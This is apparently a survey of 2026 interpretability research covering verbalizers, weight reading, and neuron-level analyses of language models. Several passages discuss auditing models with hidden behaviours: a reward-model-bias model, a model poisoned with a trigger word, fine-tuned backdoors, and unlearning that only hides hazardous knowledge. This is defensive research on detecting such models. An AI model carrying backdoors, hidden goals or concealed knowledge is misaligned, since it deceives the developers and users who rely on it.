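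Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setup. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected it to the other behaviors. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data. They did not help when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, because a simple search of that data quickly found the documents about the Oxford study. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found.

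Two conditions favored the NLA. First, earlier work had located the relevant feature in one layer, and the group trained the NLA on that layer. NLAs from a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already been trained on the same invented documents. Its descriptions may draw partly on what it learned from those documents instead of on the activation. That would still give an auditor useful information about the target, but it is weaker evidence about what the target was computing at that moment.

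Training a new natural language autoencoder (NLA) for every version of a model would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned copies, with little loss in fraction of variance explained.

### SAEVerbalizer

In August 2026 Meng and colleagues applied verbalization to SAE features. Their system, SAEVerbalizer, receives only a feature's decoder direction, which is its column of $W_{dec}$. It adds this direction to a language model's activations at one layer while the model reads a fixed prompt, and the model writes an explanation of the feature. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers after that one, so that the earlier layers would still represent text as they did when the SAE was trained.

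The training data for each dictionary were 12,000 to 48,000 explanations from Neuronpedia. A language model had removed explanations that were vague or that the examples did not support. For new features, another model judged whether SAEVerbalizer's explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table gives the rate of agreement after training on 12,000 explanations. The dictionary's training method prioritizes the low-numbered features.

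| Subject model | Layer | Features from the whole dictionary | Low-numbered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 20.2% | 46.0% |

Larger models did much better, and late layers were harder. With 48,000 training explanations, agreement for layer 16 of the largest model rose to 56.1% over the whole dictionary.

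These scores measure how well SAEVerbalizer reproduces explanations based on examples, so they can't show whether its own explanations are better where the two differ. Meng and colleagues argue that explanations based on examples are superficial, but they trained their system on such explanations, and it may have inherited their mistakes. The verbalizer also receives only a feature's decoder direction, although the encoder determines when the feature is active. It might therefore struggle to distinguish a feature for "stop" from one for "stop" after "don't".

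Once trained, SAEVerbalizer saves compute because it can explain a new feature without running the subject model on millions of tokens to collect examples. It also works on other dictionaries for the same model. To use it on a different model, researchers train a small adapter, made up of a matrix and an offset, that converts one model's activations into the other's. They train the adapter on ordinary text, without explanations.

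### Reading weights directly

Activations exist only while a model runs, but its weights can be read without running it. On November 2, 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network does from its weights alone. They had trained networks to play simplified versions of four classic games on a 10-by-10 grid. Astra read one network's 17,253 weights as plain text, without running any code, and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. The next day, Willison (2026) described getting a much smaller open model to do the same in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*.

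Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced the central result in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The small Qwen model was less reliable than Willison's post suggests, with 50 correct answers out of 132, but it still did better than on shuffled weights, where it got 17 of 116.

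What the models read is mostly the first layer. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, pointed out that each input to these networks stands for one grid cell and one labeled kind of object, such as "agent". For input $c$, the size of its weights into the 32 neurons of the first layer is

$$n_c = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} W_{cj}^2}$$

Plotting these sizes on the grid shows the row where Breakout's paddle moves or the corridors of Pac-Man's maze. The pattern appears because an input that is never active during training keeps its small initial weights. A person can often recognize the game from the plot.

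Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on games that the original study had not used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it incorrectly said that the player caught moles by stepping on them. It described the layout of another game, about a falling asteroid, almost exactly, but never identified the spaceship at the bottom as the source of the bullets. Another study, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), concluded that the model it tested relied on "local arithmetic plus priors" and did not trace how information flows through the weights.

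The results are weaker for language models. Astra read the weights of two small language models and had to pick the one that researchers had poisoned to write gibberish after a trigger word. It was right in 10 of 10 runs when they had poisoned the model throughout training. When they had poisoned it through a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time. It never found the trigger or described what the poisoned model did.

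In one case, models did produce an exact explanation from weights. Astra had written a Breakout network weight by weight, and two models translated it back into Python. The models could analyze the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Huang and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a programming language might suit explanations better than English, and these programs were unambiguous. But only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, because Astra had designed it as a set of rules. Ordinary training makes nearly all weights nonzero, and Goworek and colleagues did not show that the same translation works on a trained network.

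## Autumn 2026: research agents return to neurons

In 2026 researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, partly because it had studied what activates a neuron much more than how it affects the rest of the network. Researchers can study neurons without training an extra model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a verbalizer, that can misrepresent the network it is supposed to explain.

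### Circuits of about 100 neurons

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could handle a point of grammar. The model read openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the Transluce group measured how much higher it scored the correct next word, "have", than the incorrect "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this difference, left the top $k$ alone and set all the others to their average activations. They graded the resulting circuit by its faithfulness,

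$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the average score difference in the whole model, $m(C)$ is the difference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with every neuron at its average. If these are 4.0, 3.8 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. The group also did the reverse, averaging out only the circuit, to check that the preference for the correct verb disappeared.

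About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features from Llama Scope were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had favored features over neurons, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices. First, researchers had represented "neurons" by the numbers a feed-forward layer outputs (the $h$ of the transformer formula) instead of the activations $a_j$ inside it. The function $f$ acts on each $a_j$ separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual activations during training. This fits the 2017 rotation experiment, in which mixing a layer's units destroyed most of their matches with human concepts. Nothing similar encourages concepts to line up with individual entries of $h$. Switching to $a_j$ made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

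The second choice was how to estimate a neuron's influence. The better method, RelP, takes the change in the neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence and multiplies it by the gradient of the score difference. It computes this gradient using linear approximations in place of the model's nonlinear steps.

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can describe. Choosing between two verb forms is also an easy task, and the group tried a harder one in which the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as identifying the city's state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

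### Cats, cars and the case against superposition

In his essay of October 15, Cammarata made the much broader claim that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. In the circuit that introduced the idea in *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata wrote that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knew of no other published circuit like it.

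Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything", 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how his team reexamined this circuit and InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars. Researchers had originally relied on images generated to maximize a neuron's activation. The training set contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in those images regardless of what the neuron responded to. The team made the generated images follow the activation patterns of real photographs, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron most. They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, and that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat activate the cat-and-car neuron, and round shapes suppress it.

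The first neuron's new label, "V shape", explains more than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect flames. But it is a less natural description of cat legs, which were also on the original list. It could also be far too broad. To test this, researchers would need to collect pictures of V shapes without cats or cars and count how many leave the neuron inactive.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up new concepts during training, each related to an earlier one. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person can follow these steps. Under superposition, by contrast, concepts share a neuron because they don't interfere with each other, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the others.

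One difficulty is that people can connect almost any two things given enough steps. Better evidence comes from watching a neuron change over training, which Cammarata says has confirmed the pattern everywhere he has looked.

He also has evidence from experiments on vision models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He updated the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons became easy to interpret. If superposition had come from a shortage of neurons, this change should not have removed it.

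Gao Yunyi reports another experiment, in which the team cut one of InceptionV1's layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons remained readable but became more general. One responded to curves and rings of all kinds, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that a network short of neurons starts packing unrelated concepts together, but the layer may be an easy case. Packing works when concepts rarely occur together. Curves occur in most photographs, whereas a language model has to store many facts that rarely come up.

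### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

Cammarata's most quoted figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

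A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. In many recent models a neuron's activation is a product,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

where $g$ (the "gate") and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the same input. If $g = 3$, the gate is open, and the activation is about 5.7 for $u = 2$ and −5.7 for $u = -2$. If $g = -3$ the gate is nearly closed, and even $u = -2$ gives only about 0.3.

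| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Item counted | Whole neurons | Poles, two per neuron |
| Source of the explanation | GPT-4 read a few excerpts | Agents ran experiments and traced connections |
| Test | Do predicted activations match the real ones? | Does the pole have one main job? |

Counting poles rather than neurons makes a large difference by itself. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Those two jobs can be unrelated, so a neuron could count as two successes by the 2026 standard and still be polysemantic by the 2020 definition.

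The 2023 figure also depends on a cut-off. If it refers to all of GPT-2 XL, 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons, three times as many as the 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. A neuron could fail the 2023 test for reasons unrelated to its meaning, for example because the simulator made poor use of a good explanation.

Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally. The figure depends on which activations researchers dismiss as too weak and on what they count as one thing. One neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but his tool used only earlier text and so missed the connection. In a few smaller samples, counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

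NeuronScope's count of about five groups of meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows how much depends on the definition.

*AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* ("Is AI About to Crack the AI Black Box?"; DeepTech, 2026), a Chinese article about the essay, also cautions that the two percentages are not comparable. Running the 2026 agents on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the increase comes from better tools.

### What Goodfire measured

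On November 10, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this kind of model has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% in the chosen experts to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Researchers can therefore ignore most of a neuron's weak activity, which is usually the hardest part to explain. This does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because different neurons remain active on different tokens.

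inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, qualified this result. Goodfire had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but had left alone a "shared expert" that processes every token. Including it raises the share kept to about 18%. The follow-up study then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Four families of ordinary models, without experts, gave the following results.

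| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. This is consistent with Transluce's circuits of 100 neurons, which had to preserve only the choice between two forms of a verb, whereas here the model had to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a complete account of one prediction would still involve a great many of them.

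Tigges and colleagues next examined cases in which a neuron was strongly active. For each case, they traced which earlier neurons had driven the activation and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes group texts by how the network processes them rather than by how similar they look to a reader, so two texts on different subjects can share a mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

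Finally, research agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the group tested in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulator predicted the activation on each token in text where the neuron is highly active. The group put these values into the model in place of the real ones, and they undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
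- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is a share of the most that could be restored, not of the full increase in loss. For example, if ablating a neuron adds 0.010 to the loss, and at most 0.008 of that can be restored, simulated activations that restore 0.0058 score about 73%. OpenAI's 2023 ablation score was similar, and averaged only 0.3 to 0.6 even for explanations with a correlation of 0.9. The two scores use different baselines and different text, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

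### Testing the 95% against near misses

The 95% accuracy has the same weakness as earlier detection scores, because random text contains few near misses. For example, one neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If 2% of random passages contain "stop" in some other context, a judge using the explanation "the word stop" would be right on all the active passages and 98% of the random ones, for an accuracy of 99%. If every inactive passage contained "stop", its accuracy would be 50%. If strong activations are rare, a judge that is right 95% of the time can still flag more inactive passages than active ones.

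The other two tests only partly make up for this. The simulation covers text where the neuron is highly active, so an explanation has few chances to wrongly predict activity. Writing text that produces a record activation is impressive, but the explanation "stop after don't" would also pass that test, even though it leaves out "won't".

The most relevant evidence, which DeepTech reports from Cammarata's essay, is an experiment on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents used each neuron's explanation to write some texts that should activate it and others that were close in meaning but should not. The neurons activated strongly on 76% of the first kind and 11% of the second. With equal numbers of each, that would be an accuracy of about 83%, noticeably lower than 95%.

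This is still a good result. In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited the best 0.6% of OpenAI's explanations and found that 64% of the inputs that fitted an explanation activated the neuron at all. The 76% figure is for randomly chosen neurons and counts only strong activations, although it excludes explanations that the team could not properly evaluate. A model wrote all the texts from the explanation, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the neuron's activity the explanation misses.

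testingthewaters wanted Goodfire to use stranger inputs as well, including jailbreaks, gibberish, made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which cause odd behavior. Safety researchers most need explanations when a model does something unexpected, and a description that works on ordinary web text may not work there.

### What a neuron adds to the output

On November 23, Anthropic published two posts that studied neurons through their outputs. Jasmine Shone, who worked on them as an Anthropic fellow, wrote them with Lisa Dunlap. A neuron adds the same vector $v_j$, multiplied by its activation, to the model's computation no matter what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore asked how that vector affects the rest of the model.

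Their main example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. Someone who saw only those passages would probably call it polysemantic. Choi and colleagues based their 2024 description of this neuron on activating text, and the description doesn't mention John.

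Shone and Dunlap read such vectors with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that estimates how a small change at one layer affects later layers, averaged over many tokens. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This result bears on superposition because a neuron shared between unrelated concepts should often add something of both.

The strength of this evidence depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some of the positions the J-lens averages over are very noisy and corrupt the result. The readout might also miss a second concept because no word expresses it. In addition to using readouts, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers an old worry that each layer uses its own code.

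They also looked at how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong, which agrees with the 2023 audit, where changing a single neuron never changed an answer. But most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. If this holds, researchers can read how the model recalls a fact even though no single neuron represents it.

### Detection, steering and auditing

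The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on their top-activating passages, their descriptions and their J-lens readouts.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly done worse than linear probes in 2025. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice when good labels are available. Neurons are more useful when there are no labeled examples yet, and they don't require training a dictionary.

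Neurons did better at steering. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models with hidden behaviors, by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The test models included some with backdoors, which cause misbehavior only after a trigger, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviors. This method requires the original model's weights, so it suits a developer checking its own fine-tuning better than an outsider who has only the finished model.

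They then examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge through mechanisms that resemble backdoors, instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers could easily miss this, so the finding is one of the better arguments for looking at neurons.

### Replies from the other side

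Several researchers thought that people were reading too much into Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

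Hilton's figure is compatible with a 90% success rate for single neurons, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that his findings are not a full solution.

Gao Yunyi also criticizes sparse autoencoders directly. He reports that their features respond to several times as broad a range of inputs as the original neurons, and suggests that the features may be artifacts of the tool. But features become narrower as dictionaries grow, as Anthropic's base64 feature did, so the features may be broad only because the dictionary was small.

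Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons. The residual stream has to carry the results of every layer in a limited number of dimensions, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do. Overlapping concepts also interfere with one another, and she thinks superposition everywhere would produce too much noise for the network to compute reliably. The drawbacks of correcting those errors would probably outweigh the benefits.

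If she is right, many of the apparently conflicting results are consistent. Transluce, Goodfire and the Anthropic researchers all studied feed-forward neurons. Many of the best-known dictionaries, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, describe the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues had found the individual axes no easier to explain than random directions. In that case, researchers could explain feed-forward layers neuron by neuron but would still need a dictionary, a probe or a verbalizer to read the residual stream.
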